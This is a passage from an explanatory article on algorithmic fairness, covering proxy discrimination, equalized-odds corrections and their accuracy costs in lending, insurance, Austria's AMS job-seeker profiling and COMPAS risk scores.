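The sports car now costs €200 more to insure, which is the car's own effect on claims. The typical gap between price and expected claims is €100, larger than the €60 from ignoring only sex but much smaller than the €190 from also ignoring the car. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method of this kind and also found that it preserves more accuracy than banning contentious variables. In a linear model, the analyst can fit all the weights together and then set the attribute's weight to zero, adding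 a constant if necessary to keep the average price right.

In Scenario I, averaging out the group makes the lender decide on the record alone. Home language gets no weight in a model that includes the group, and the averaged score passes 50% exactly when the record is above 0. The lender therefore satisfies equalized odds. In Scenario II, averaging leaves the wealth score unchanged, so the lender still fails equalized odds.

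*A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) sets up a model in which the permitted information fully describes the distribution of claims, so the protected attribute adds nothing and the price involves no proxy discrimination. The price still fails all three of the most popular group-fairness criteria, so removing the guess about a person's group by averaging does not guarantee equal statistics across groups.

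The method also needs enough data to separate a feature's effect from the group's. If 99.9% of sports-car drivers were men, the insurer would have little data on women who drive sports cars, making it hard to tell how much of the extra cost came from the car. Fagan cites research by Talia Gillis showing that widespread correlations make such estimates unstable. Fagan also cites work by Kristen Altenburger and Daniel Ho showing that Pope and Sydnor's approach often depends on the attribute being independent of the other predictors.

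In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020), Yang and Dobbie propose two statistical corrections that work even if every input is correlated with race. According to Fagan, one removes the part of each feature that correlates with race. The other estimates the weights from a group assumed to have been treated fairly, then applies them to everyone. Everyone in that group has the same value of the protected attribute, so no feature can pick up the attribute's weight.

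Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, instead measure how each input differs between groups among people with the same outcome, and then remove that difference. In Scenario I, this leaves only the record, just as averaging does. But in Scenario II, it turns wealth into wealth minus group, the score that Hardt and colleagues call corrective discrimination. The choice between the methods therefore depends on whether the aim is to stop guessing people's groups or to equalize the treatment of people with the same outcome.

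On New York bail data, their method eliminated the disparity and made the predictions more accurate. This is compatible with the theory that the optimal predictor uses all available information, because researchers can observe pretrial misconduct only for defendants whom a judge released, and an algorithm fitted to those cases may be far from optimal for everyone else.

All these methods require data on the protected attribute, which many firms do not collect. Prince and Schwarcz suggest that the law could require firms to collect and disclose this data, and to use models that isolate the predictive power of acceptable features.

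### Fairness constraints without the attribute

Another popular method uses the protected attribute during training but keeps it out of the finished model. Training penalizes the model when its predictions differ too much between groups, so the model learns to reduce those differences using the remaining features. Lipton and colleagues call such methods disparate learning processes. Their appeal is that groups get similar approval rates and the model makes decisions without using anyone's group.

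A model without access to the protected attribute can favour a group only by favouring people who resemble its members. Lipton and colleagues show this with simulated hiring data. Past employers had hired on experience alone, and women had about 5 years of it on average, compared with 11 for men. Women also had longer hair, which had never affected hiring. A model trained to equalize hiring rates came close by rewarding long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom the past employers would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men they would have turned down.

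The same thing can happen in Scenario I. Suppose the lender must approve the same share of each group but sees the 90% proxy instead of the group. It can approve people with a proxy of +1 if their record is above 0.97, and people with a proxy of −1 if their record is above −0.97. Half of each group then gets a loan. But among people in group −1 with a record of 0, those whose home language is typical of the group get a loan, and the others don't.

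Lipton and colleagues also used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's program in computer science at a large American university. The program had admitted men and women at nearly the same rate, so the researchers simulated bias by changing 25% of the women's admissions to rejections. The remaining features only weakly predicted an applicant's sex. In the test data, the constrained model rejected 43 applicants whom an ordinary model admitted. Five of them were women, all with features more typical of male applicants.

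A simpler method used sex openly to set different thresholds for men and women. At the same accuracy as the constrained model, it raised the admission rate for women from 77.6% to 78.3% of the rate for men. The thresholds could also make the two rates about equal while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy, which the constrained model could not do at any setting.

Separate thresholds for each group do at least as well as any other method that approves the same number of people from each group. The proof is that thresholds select the people in each group with the highest probability of success, so a method that selects different people must pass over someone for a member of the same group with a lower probability. This assumes that the probabilities are known, and Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that poor or unrepresentative data can make them hard to estimate.

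Constrained training also gives developers a bad incentive to add features that reveal the group but have nothing to do with the outcome, because these can improve the model's results. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) gives the example of a graduate program that wants to admit more women. Its model may favour fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over male-dominated ones such as machine learning. This would disadvantage women who want to enter machine learning and could reinforce the segregation the program was trying to reduce.

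### Measuring proxies

To decide which features need attention, an institution needs to measure how strongly each one acts as a proxy. Recently proposed tests measure different things, so a feature that passes one may fail another.

Fagan's proxy power is meant to measure how much of the variation in an outcome a protected attribute explains indirectly through a model's features. If two loan models were equally accurate but had proxy powers for race of 0.08 and 0.05, Fagan would require the lender to use the model with the lower value. Small differences could count as ties because the measurements are imprecise.

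Fagan suggests two ways to calculate proxy power. One multiplies each feature's correlation with the protected attribute by its importance for predicting the outcome, and adds up the results. This counts direct predictors as well as pure proxies, so the wealth score in Scenario II would have high proxy power even though the group adds nothing to it.

The other method adds race to the finished model and checks how much more of the variation it explains. If the share explained rises from 65% to 70%, race accounts for 5 percentage points. But this can rank models in the wrong order, because it measures what race could still contribute, which shrinks as the model's features reveal more about race. In Scenario I, group membership adds a lot of information to the record, so a lender that uses only the record would appear to have high proxy power. If the lender also used a perfect proxy, adding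 the group would change nothing, and the lender's measured proxy power would be zero.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, ask how well all the features together reveal the group. They train a separate model to predict the protected attribute and measure its success by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They include it in what they call a data bias profile, along with measures of underrepresentation and of bias in the recorded outcomes.

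They tested how proxies interact with biased outcomes by changing favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones for members of the disadvantaged group, in the training data only. They then checked the models against unaltered data. No model received the protected attribute as an input. The last three columns show the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's.

| Data and protected attribute | How well other features reveal the group (AUC) | Gap, no outcomes changed | Gap, 20% changed | Gap, all changed |
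|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.998 | 1 point | 9 points | 48 points |
| Census incomes, marital status | 0.989 | 36 points | 43 points | 63 points |
| Crime in communities, ethnicity | 0.985 | 33 points | 39 points | 67 points |
| Census incomes, sex | 0.935 | 8 points | 21 points | 55 points |
| Photographs of skin conditions, skin type | 0.895 | 9 points | 16 points | 28 points |
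| German credit, age | 0.794 | 7 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| COMPAS, race | 0.694 | 17 points | 21 points | 15 points |
| Census employment, ethnicity | 0.682 | 5 points | 5 points | 9 points |

Biased outcomes caused the most harm where the other features revealed the group almost perfectly. A model that can identify the group can learn to predict bad outcomes for that group alone. When it can't identify the group, it tends to spread the error over everyone, and the true positive rate fell for the advantaged group too in the German credit, COMPAS and employment data.

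The data sets differ in other ways, so the pattern across rows is only suggestive. But Ceccon and colleagues also removed proxies one at a time from the census data, and found that biased outcomes then had less effect. Removing the feature most closely correlated with marital status greatly reduced the disparities in the income data. A similar deletion from the employment data, where proxies were weak, made almost no difference. X-rays have no such column to delete, although a patient's sex can be predicted from them almost perfectly.

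Ceccon and colleagues do not say how high an AUC is too high, and they admit that it may be impossible to tell biased data from data that accurately record a difference between groups.

An average measure like AUC can miss a feature that reveals the group for only a few people. Fagan imagines a college whose applicants' high schools predict race perfectly for the 20% who attended segregated schools, but much less well for the rest. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a test for such cases that divides a feature's values into ranges and finds the highest share of group members in any range. Sharma calls this share the feature's proxy capacity, and the feature fails if it reaches a threshold.

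The threshold has to depend on the size of the group. Finding a range in which 95% of people belong to a certain group is much more surprising if the group makes up 3% of the population than if it makes up half. Sharma therefore fixes the strength of the evidence, B, which is how many times likelier a group member is than a non-member to fall in the range. For a group that makes up a share π of the population, the threshold is

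$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}$$

With B = 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population and 83% for one that makes up a fifth.

Sharma simulated a feature with an overall correlation of only 0.02 with membership in a group that made up a fifth of the population. Within one narrow range of the feature, however, 91% of people belonged to that group. In census data, the test identified "husband" as a proxy for being male and "wife" for being female. Mutual information, a common average measure, linked Asian or Pacific Islander ancestry more strongly to being born in the United States than to being born in China, India or Vietnam.

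Sharma proposes adjusting the feature instead of deleting it. A second model calculates a correction for each person from the features that passed the test. It uses the protected attribute only in training, where it learns to make the feature a weaker proxy while changing its values as little as possible.

In data on Californian incomes, people whose race was recorded as "some other race" made up 11.7% of the sample but about 29% of those without a high-school diploma. Education therefore narrowly failed the test with B = 3. At one setting, the adjustment reduced the 29% to 16% and kept about three quarters of education's value for predicting income. Adding random noise instead removed nearly all of that value for a comparable reduction. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lending company that funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

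The result depends heavily on B, which each institution chooses. The 90% proxy in Scenario I has a strength of 0.9/0.1, or 9, so it fails with B = 3 but passes with B = 19, even though it produces a 27-point gap in true positive rates. Sharma suggests choosing B based on features that lenders already consider acceptable, such as credit scores. But if those features strongly predict race, new features that predict it equally well will also pass.

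Sharma also acknowledges that several features that each pass on their own can still reveal the group when combined. In Scenario I, a feature that matches the group 80% of the time has a strength of 4. If three such features are independent within each group and all point to the same group, their combined strength is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, and the person has a 98.5% chance of belonging to that group. Sharma would leave such combinations to a separate check for unequal outcomes between groups.

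## How equalized odds is enforced and what it costs

Removing proxies can make a lender's predictions less accurate and still leave its error rates unequal. Hardt and colleagues correct the decisions instead. The lender trains its predictor as usual, then overrides some of the predictions so that its decisions satisfy equalized odds. Computer scientists call this post-processing, and planning it requires only the prediction, group and outcome for each past applicant.

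### A point both groups can reach

The method is easiest to follow on a graph with the false positive rate on the x-axis and the true positive rate on the y-axis. Each group is one point. In the first table, group 1 is at (40%, 90%) and group 0 is at (4%, 36%). Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point.

The lender can move a group's point by overriding predictions. Refusing everyone in group 1 moves its point to (0%, 0%), approving everyone moves it to (100%, 100%), and reversing every prediction moves it to (60%, 10%). By randomly mixing these policies with the original one, the lender can reach any point in the four-sided region whose corners are these three points and the original. For example, if it approves a random half of the people in group 1 with a favourable prediction and nobody else in the group, the point moves to (20%, 45%).

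Group 0 has its own region, and the lender can choose any point where the two regions overlap. Suppose a bad loan costs three times what a good loan earns, so the lender breaks even when 75% of borrowers repay. The most profitable shared point is then (21%, 47%), and the table shows how the lender reaches it.

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of approval with a score of 0.9 | 53% | 100% |
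| Chance of approval with a score of 0.4 | 0% | 18% |
| Repayers approved, before and after | 90% and 47% | 36% and 47% |
| Defaulters approved, before and after | 40% and 21% | 4% and 21% |

The lender's profit falls by 71%. If it broke even at 82%, as in the original example, it would lose money at every shared point where it made any loans, so its best option would be to refuse everyone.

The same calculation works for any yes-or-no predictor. Write p with two subscripts for the chance that the lender approves someone, given the original prediction and the group, in that order. Write h for the share of people with outcome y in a group whom the original predictor approved. The lender chooses the four chances, each between 0 and 1, that minimize its expected cost while satisfying

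$$h_{y,0}\,p_{1,0} + (1-h_{y,0})\,p_{0,0} = h_{y,1}\,p_{1,1} + (1-h_{y,1})\,p_{0,1} \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

The left side is group 0's approval rate after the correction, and the right side is group 1's. The expected cost is also a weighted sum of the four chances, plus a constant. This makes the problem a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

### Thresholds and coin flips

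A lender with a detailed score has more options, because each threshold gives a group a different point. Lowering the threshold traces the group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve from (0%, 0%) to (100%, 100%). The better the score predicts, the closer the curve comes to the top left corner. The lender can also reach points below the curve by choosing between thresholds at random. The groups can share any point that lies under both curves, so the lower curve sets the limit.

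In Scenario I the two curves coincide, so one threshold per group is enough. The lender requires a score (a + x₂) above 1 from group +1 and above −1 from group −1. In both groups, this means a record (x₂) above 0. The thresholds correspond to repayment chances of 88% for group +1 and 12% for group −1.

More often, one group's curve is higher, and the lender has to move that group to a point below its own curve. Any such point lies on a straight line between two points on the curve, so the lender needs only two thresholds. It approves everyone above the upper threshold, refuses everyone below the lower one, and approves people in between at random with a fixed probability.

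Equal opportunity is easier to achieve than equalized odds because only the true positive rates have to match across groups. A continuous ROC curve passes through every true positive rate from 0 to 100%, so the lender can always find one threshold for each group that gives the rate it wants, without randomizing any decisions.

### How good the corrected predictor is

The correction uses only an applicant's score and group. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score is statistically optimal, using other features as well would not improve the result. Any predictor that satisfies equalized odds and uses all the features can be converted into an equally good one that uses only score and group. The conversion replaces each person's features with those of a random applicant from the same group with the same score, then applies the original predictor. People who share a group and an optimal score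 repay equally often regardless of their other features, so the replacement leaves the error rates and expected loss unchanged.

Real scores are only approximately optimal. Let d be the largest difference, in any group and at any threshold, between the true or false positive rates of the lender's score and those of the optimal score. If no mistake costs more than 1, then

$$\text{expected cost} \le \text{lowest possible cost under equalized odds} + 2\sqrt{2}\,d$$

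If the rates never differ by more than one percentage point, the corrected predictor makes at most 2.8 more mistakes per 100 applicants than the best predictor that satisfies equalized odds. That predictor may itself be poor, so Hardt and colleagues advise lenders to look for better features and more data, and to use the correction only when they have no other way to improve the score.

The guarantee fails if the lender starts with too little information. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which half of all applicants repay. Suppose group membership matches the outcome 95% of the time, a financial record matches it 90% of the time, and the two are unrelated among people with the same outcome. When they disagree, the group is more reliable, so the most accurate yes-or-no predictor follows the group and ignores the record.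 A lender that keeps only those predictions cannot tell applicants in the same group apart, so it can satisfy equalized odds only by guessing, and it is wrong half the time. Using the record alone would have satisfied equalized odds with an error rate of only 10%.

The lender could have avoided this by keeping the probabilities. In the group that usually repays, people with a good record have a 99% chance of repaying and people with a bad one have a 68% chance. In the other group, the chances are 32% and 1%. A separate threshold for each group, set between its two probabilities, separates good records from bad ones.

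Keeping the probabilities doesn't help if the model is too simple. A model limited to one feature will use the group instead of the record, and no later correction can recover the information in the record. Woodworth and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the gap in error rates during training, then correcting what remains with fresh data. Tang and Zhang (2022) similarly prove in *Attainability and Optimality* that correcting a finished yes-or-no predictor can never beat training with the fairness requirement from the start.

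Training a classifier to satisfy equalized odds is harder, however. Woodworth and colleagues prove that finding the best such classifier is computationally intractable in general. Requiring exact equality in a sample is also a mistake. If the sample contains two repayers from one group and three from the other, their approval rates can match only if the lender approves all five or none.

### Looking up the group

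The corrected rule needs each applicant's group at decision time, so it replaces one kind of group-based prediction with another, which the law may forbid. In Scenario I, this second use of the group cancels the first. In Scenario II, it is the "corrective discrimination" described earlier. Hardt and colleagues also call it "predictive affirmative action", because it shifts the score in favour of the group with the lower base rate to compensate for a flaw in prediction.

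An uncertain score tends to exaggerate the difference between the groups. In both scenarios, 88% of group +1 and 12% of group −1 repay, a gap of 76 percentage points. The optimal rule approves 92% and 8%, a gap of 84 points. The score is also more closely correlated with the group than repayment is (0.83 compared with 0.76). The correction more than removes this exaggeration. It approves 76% of group +1 and 24% of group −1, a gap of 52 points, which is well below the gap in repayment.

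### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues compared five lending rules on 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003 for people recorded as Asian, white, Hispanic or black. They assumed loans make money when at least 82% of borrowers do not default.

| Rule | How the lender sets thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | For each race, the score at which 82% do not default | 100% |
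| Race-blind | One score for everyone, at which 82% do not default | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Same approval rate for non-defaulters of every race | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Same approval rates for non-defaulters and for defaulters of every race | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Same approval rate for every race | 69.8% |

Ignoring race costs the lender almost nothing but does little for equality. Under both the maximum-profit and race-blind rules, black people who would not default have a much harder time qualifying than others who would not default. Under demographic parity, they have an easier time qualifying than those others.

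Equal opportunity reduces profit by 7.2%, less than a quarter of the reduction under demographic parity. Equalized odds reduces it by 19.8%, more than twice as much as equal opportunity. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts for real lenders, because the researchers counted a default on any account. An 18% chance of default on some account corresponds to only about a 2% chance of default on a particular new loan. The researchers chose the broader outcome because its higher default rate makes the difference between equalized odds and equal opportunity easier to see.

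### When one group is hard to predict

Equalized odds costs so much in this study because credit scores predict repayment better for white people than for the other groups. Under equal opportunity, the lender can still use that extra accuracy to avoid white defaulters, but equalized odds prevents this by also requiring the same approval rate for defaulters of every race.

To isolate the effect, suppose half of the people in each of two groups repay. The lender has good records, with noise of 0.5, for the group that makes up 90% of applicants, and poorer records, with noise of 1, for the other group. The last column of the table replaces equal error rates with a requirement that the lender approve at least 90% of the people who would repay in each group.

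| | No requirement | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds | Minimum of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved, large and small group | 97.7% and 84.1% | 96.7% and 96.7% | 84.1% and 84.1% | 97.7% and 90% |
| Defaulters approved, large and small group | 2.3% and 15.9% | 1.5% and 43.5% | 15.9% and 15.9% | 2.3% and 23.6% |
| Mistakes per 100 applicants | 3.6 | 4.5 | 15.9 | 3.7 |

The lender can satisfy equalized odds by randomly reversing one in seven of its decisions about the large group. Its decisions about the small group stay the same, so nobody in that group gains.

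Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They object to making a better-off group worse off only to make two numbers equal, but not to losses that are needed to help a worse-off group. The problem is clearest in medicine, where missing more cancers in one group does nothing for patients in another. The credit study is a milder example. Equalized odds made lending more cautious there, so people of every race who would not default found it slightly harder to get a loan.

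Mittelstadt and colleagues would instead "level up" by setting minimum rates that every group must reach, as in the last column. The lender then helps repayers in the small group without harming anyone in the large one, and makes hardly any more mistakes overall. But it approves more defaulters in the small group, and someone has to choose the minimum. Approval rates for repayers in the two groups also still differ by almost 8 points, which will not satisfy people who think the groups should have equal chances.

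Equalized odds gives the lender a strong reason to fix the poor records. If the lender reduced the noise in the small group's records to 0.5, its mistakes would fall from 15.9 to 2.3 per 100 applicants. Without the requirement, the same improvement would reduce them only from 3.6 to 2.3. But if the lender can't get better records, or decides to stop lending instead, the large group's losses bring no benefit.

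### Leaving decisions to chance

A coin toss is hard to justify to an applicant who is refused because of it. Two applicants from the same group with identical records can get different answers, and someone can be refused while a person with a lower score is approved. In the example above, the lender refuses people in the large group even though it has good reason to expect they would repay.

Tang and Zhang show that a rule usually has to make some decisions at random if its error rates must match exactly across groups. A rule without randomness satisfies equalized odds only if it happens to approve the same share of repayers in every group and the same share of defaulters in every group. A rule with some randomness can satisfy equalized odds under mild conditions and still predict better than chance. Tang and Zhang also warn that random predictions may have harmful social effects.

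If small gaps are acceptable, a fixed rule is sometimes enough. Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024) prove in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification* that for any permitted gap above zero, the most accurate rule need not involve randomness, provided that the quantities it uses vary continuously and jointly among applicants. This condition fails when the lender knows everyone's group, because those quantities then depend only on a person's group and probability of repaying. In the example with a large and a small group, the lender would still need the coin. A lender that wants to avoid the coin can choose equal opportunity, but it would then treat defaulters unequally.

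### Settling for a smaller gap

Allowing some gap between the groups also reduces the loss of accuracy. In Scenario I, the optimal rule has a gap of 47.7 points both among repayers and among defaulters. The table shows the fewest mistakes the lender can make if it must keep both gaps below a limit.

| Largest gap allowed | Mistakes per 100 applicants |
|---|---|
| No limit | 8.0 |
| 40 points | 8.1 |
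| 30 points | 8.8 |
| 20 points | 10.3 |
| 10 points | 12.6 |
| 0 points | 15.9 |

If the lender cuts the gap to 20 points, it makes 2.3 more mistakes per 100 applicants, and removing the rest of the gap adds another 5.6. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) prove in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* that this pattern holds generally. Each further point of reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before, whether the gap is in approval rates, true positive rates or false positive rates.

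They also work out the best rule for each of these measures when the lender knows the group and repayment probabilities vary continuously. It is a separate threshold for each group. For demographic parity, with both kinds of mistake equally bad, the thresholds on the probability of repayment are

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{t}{2p_1} \text{ for group 1} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{2}-\frac{t}{2p_0} \text{ for group 0}$$

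where p₁ and p₀ are the groups' shares of all applicants, and t is the smallest adjustment that brings the gap within the limit. The smaller group's threshold moves further. If group 0 makes up 10% of applicants, its threshold falls by nine percentage points for every point that group 1's rises. This makes sense because changing the threshold for a small group affects few decisions.

To choose a limit, the lender needs to know the trade-off for its own applicants. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) proposes estimating it from soft labels, which give the probability of an outcome instead of a yes or no.

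### Wrong group data

The correction depends on accurate information about people's groups. In *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019) study a lender that knows each new applicant's true group but has some wrong group labels in its past data. Suppose the groups have equal numbers of repayers and a random 20% of the labels are wrong. Each labelled group then includes some people from the other group, so a 50-point gap in true positive rates looks like a 30-point gap and the lender corrects too little.

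Awasthi and colleagues prove that the correction still cannot widen either gap if the labels meet two conditions. First, among people with the same outcome, the shares of wrong labels in the two groups must add up to no more than 100%, with neither group entirely mislabelled. Second, the labelling mistakes must be unrelated to the lender's predictions once the true group and outcome are known. The second condition could plausibly hold if someone guessed race from surnames while the lender predicted repayment from income.

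Even a moderate link between being mislabelled and getting an unusual prediction can make the correction leave a larger gap than the lender started with. Awasthi and colleagues advise against using the method when a lender expects either condition to fail. When both conditions hold, wrong labels seldom make the corrected decisions less accurate, because they lead the lender to change its original predictions less.

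### Deciding without the group

Many lenders cannot look up an applicant's group at all, or may not use it. Chen and colleagues developed a correction for them that uses the protected attribute only in training. A second model estimates, from an applicant's features, how likely each combination of group and outcome is. The method then calculates two bias scores for each applicant, one for each outcome k:

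$$s_k = \frac{\text{effect of reversing the decision on the gap among people with outcome } k}{\text{confidence in the original decision}}$$

Confidence runs from 0 (an even chance) to 1 (certainty). The lender reverses a decision when a weighted sum of the two bias scores exceeds 1, and it picks the weights that preserve the most accuracy on a separate set of past cases. It therefore tends to reverse borderline decisions about people who probably belong to a particular group.

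The researchers tested this on photographs of faces, with tasks such as recognizing big noses equally well in men and women. Across six tasks, Hardt and colleagues' correction reduced accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points. The new method reduced it by 1 to 5 points at its strictest setting and left gaps of 2 to 4 points. It can use the photographs again when it changes a decision, while the older correction can use only the prediction and the group. The new method did much worse on the COMPAS data, probably because 5,278 people were too few to estimate the probabilities reliably.

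The lender no longer asks for anyone's group but still guesses it. Other recent work suggests that the best fair rules generally do this. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) describes a result by Divol and Gaucher that the optimal fair prediction "implicitly infers" the missing attribute from the other features. In *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, Yang, Huang and Chang (2025) find the same kind of rule for combinations of attributes, such as the eight groups formed by two sexes and four races. Their rule weighs the probabilities that an applicant belongs to each group.

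As with constrained training, people can gain or lose because their features are typical of one group or the other. Under demographic parity, a lender that knows each applicant's group can always favor the applicants within each group who are more likely to repay. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) shows that the best rule that doesn't use the group generally lacks a related property, envy-freeness.

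Enforcing equalized odds also reduces accuracy. In simulations in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024), classifiers with and without access to group membership did about equally well when the permitted gap between groups was large. As the limit tightened, excess error rose sharply for the classifier without access but stayed fairly stable for the one with it.

Scenario II, where repayment depends only on wealth, is an extreme case. Repayers in group −1 have the same wealth distribution as defaulters in group +1, so a lender that sees only wealth approves both at the same rate. Equalized odds then requires that rate for all other repayers and defaulters. The lender therefore approves repayers and defaulters equally often, and its predictions are right only half the time. If it also sees each applicant's group, it can satisfy equalized odds and be right 84.1% of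 the time.

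## Evidence from job-seeker, sentencing and medical scores

In lending, applicants want a high score, because people who are predicted to repay get loans. In other settings, a favourable prediction can reduce the help a person gets. An employment office may do less for people it expects to find work anyway, and a clinic may skip a test for people it expects to be healthy. Whether a group benefits when a predictor uses group membership therefore depends on both how accurate the score is and what the institution does with it.

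### Austria's job-seeker model

In October 2018 Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), announced a system to estimate each job seeker's chances of finding work. According to *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, a 2020 analysis of the system's documents, the estimate was based on employment history as well as sex, age, citizenship and health. The system used the estimate to sort job seekers into three groups.

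| Group | Predicted chance of work | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| A | Above 66% for at least 3 months' work in the next 7 months | Less, because these people will probably find work without it |
| B | Everyone else | The most |
| C | Below 25% for at least 6 months' work in the next 2 years | Less, with supervision by an outside organization |

The AMS wanted to spend its money where it would help most. In its experience, expensive programmes did little to improve the hiring chances of people in groups A and C. Advisers would see the result but make the final decision themselves.

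To explain the system, the AMS published an illustrative model that added up points for each characteristic and converted the total into a probability. Being a woman took off 0.14 points. The model also counted care duties, but only for women. The president of the AMS justified this by saying care duties had very little effect on men's job prospects. The AMS said the system captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market.

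The points are log-odds, so losing 0.14 multiplies a woman's odds of finding work by 0.87. If a man has a 68% chance of short-term work, a woman with the same record gets 65%, which moves her from group A to group B, where she can expect more support. If the long-term model made the same deduction, a man with a 27% chance would stay in group B, while a woman with the same record would get 24% and fall into group C, where she could expect less support.

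### An audit with young job seekers

The AMS had separate models for people with short or incomplete work histories. In the model for young adults, being a woman added 0.20 points, and care duties took off 1.05, but only for women. A childless young woman with a 75% chance of finding work would be in group A, but if she had a child, her chance would fall to 51% and she would move to group B. A young man with the same 75% chance would stay in group A whether or not he had children.

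Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, reconstructed this model and tried it on 678 people under 25 who had registered as job seekers in Vienna in 2014. They held out 30%, about 200 people, for testing. The AMS could not assign people this young to group C, so the model only had to separate group A from group B.

A positive prediction here means that someone will find work and needs less support. A false positive is therefore someone the model would have put in group A but who did not find work. The table compares the reconstructed model with alternatives that the researchers fitted or corrected.

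| Model | Accuracy | True positive rate, women minus men | False positive rate, women minus men | False positive rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMS model for young adults | 67% | 19 points | 19 points | 7% |
| AMS model, corrected for equalized odds | 64% | −2 points | 4 points | 11% |
| New model, ordinary training | 69% | 40 points | 23 points | 13% |
| New model, trained with a fairness constraint | 66% | 7 points | 0 points | 13% |

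The AMS model was hardly more accurate than predicting that none of these job seekers would find work, which would have been right about 66% of the time.

Its mistakes also differed by sex. Among people who failed to find work, women were much more likely than men to end up in group A and lose priority for support. Men who did find work were more likely than women who did to keep priority they did not need.

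The published figures imply that the model put about 21% of the women and 2% of the men in group A. In the test data, about 39% of women and 30% of men found work, but the model exaggerated this difference. The 0.20 points for being a woman cannot explain all of it, since they raise a 62% chance only to about 67%. Achterhold and colleagues did not work out how much came from other features, such as education.

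The equalized-odds correction nearly closed both gaps, mostly by making results worse for men, and lowered accuracy by three percentage points. The share of women in group A fell to about 14%, while the share of men rose from 2% to about 12%. Some women who needed help regained priority, but more men who needed it lost priority, so the false positive rate rose for job seekers as a whole. Training a new model with a fairness constraint worked better, because it removed the gap in false positive rates without raising the overall rate above that of ordinary training.

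The AMS model put only about 20 of the test cases in group A, so the gaps could have been considerably different if a few outcomes had changed. The results also cover only the model for young adults, and don't show how the deduction of 0.14 in the main model would have affected older women.

Another problem is that the model counts three months' work as success even if the job then ends. Achterhold and colleagues suggest that women may have found work more often because they took more short-term jobs. In that case the model would steer support away from women who would soon be unemployed again. The score also reflects the help that advisers gave people in the past, so it doesn't estimate how someone would manage without help. To spend its money well, an employment service needs to know how much support would improve a person's chances of finding work, and this may differ greatly between two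 people whose chances are the same.

### The ban and the court rulings

The AMS planned to introduce the system throughout Austria at the start of 2021. In August 2020 the country's data protection authority banned it because it found no legal basis for this kind of profiling. The AMS replied that its advisers, not the system, made the decisions. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the authority thought some decisions might still rest on the score alone.

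The AMS challenged the ban before the Federal Administrative Court and won. The court found that advisers settled on a plan only after talking to the job seeker, and that the AMS had issued guidelines to keep them from accepting the score without question. The authority then appealed, and the Supreme Administrative Court overturned the judgment and called for a new review.

The Federal Administrative Court has since ruled for the AMS again. According to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, the court found that the system was not prohibited automated decision-making or profiling because advisers kept full authority and could override the score with other information.

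The AMS won its case more than five years after the ban. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that it had already had to delete everything connected with the system in autumn 2020, losing almost all of the investment of about €2.5 million. Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, said that the service would not revive the system, and that anyone building such a tool today would probably use AI instead of regression.

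The central issue in the litigation was how much the score would influence advisers. A ruling that advisers are free to depart from a score doesn't settle how often busy advisers would do so, or whether the score should count a person's sex.

### Women's scores in criminal courts

Black and white defendants with the same COMPAS score reoffended at roughly the same rate, although the score's error rates differed by race. Women, however, reoffended less often than men with the same score. In the 2023 version of their paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel report that about 55% of women with a score of 7 in Broward County reoffended, compared with about 65% of men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, and this two-point difference held across the scale.

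COMPAS does not adjust its scores for sex, so it overstates women's risk and understates men's. A judge who treats a score of 7 the same for both sexes therefore holds women to a stricter standard, detaining them at a level of risk at which men go free. Research in many other jurisdictions has found that women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, ages and substance use.

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a rule that took sex into account could detain fewer people and prevent as much crime. Suppose judges detain everyone who scores 7 or more, and that men who score 6 reoffend 60% of the time, midway between the rates for men who score 5 and 7. Detaining 100 women who score 7 stops 55 people from reoffending. Judges could stop the same number by releasing those women and detaining 92 men who score 6, which would mean holding eight fewer people. But they would be detaining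 those men because of a statistic about their sex.

The change would also alter women's error rates. Because their scores would be lower, courts would flag fewer of the women who would not reoffend and fewer of those who would. This could move the scores closer to equalized odds or further from it, depending on the two groups' initial error rates.

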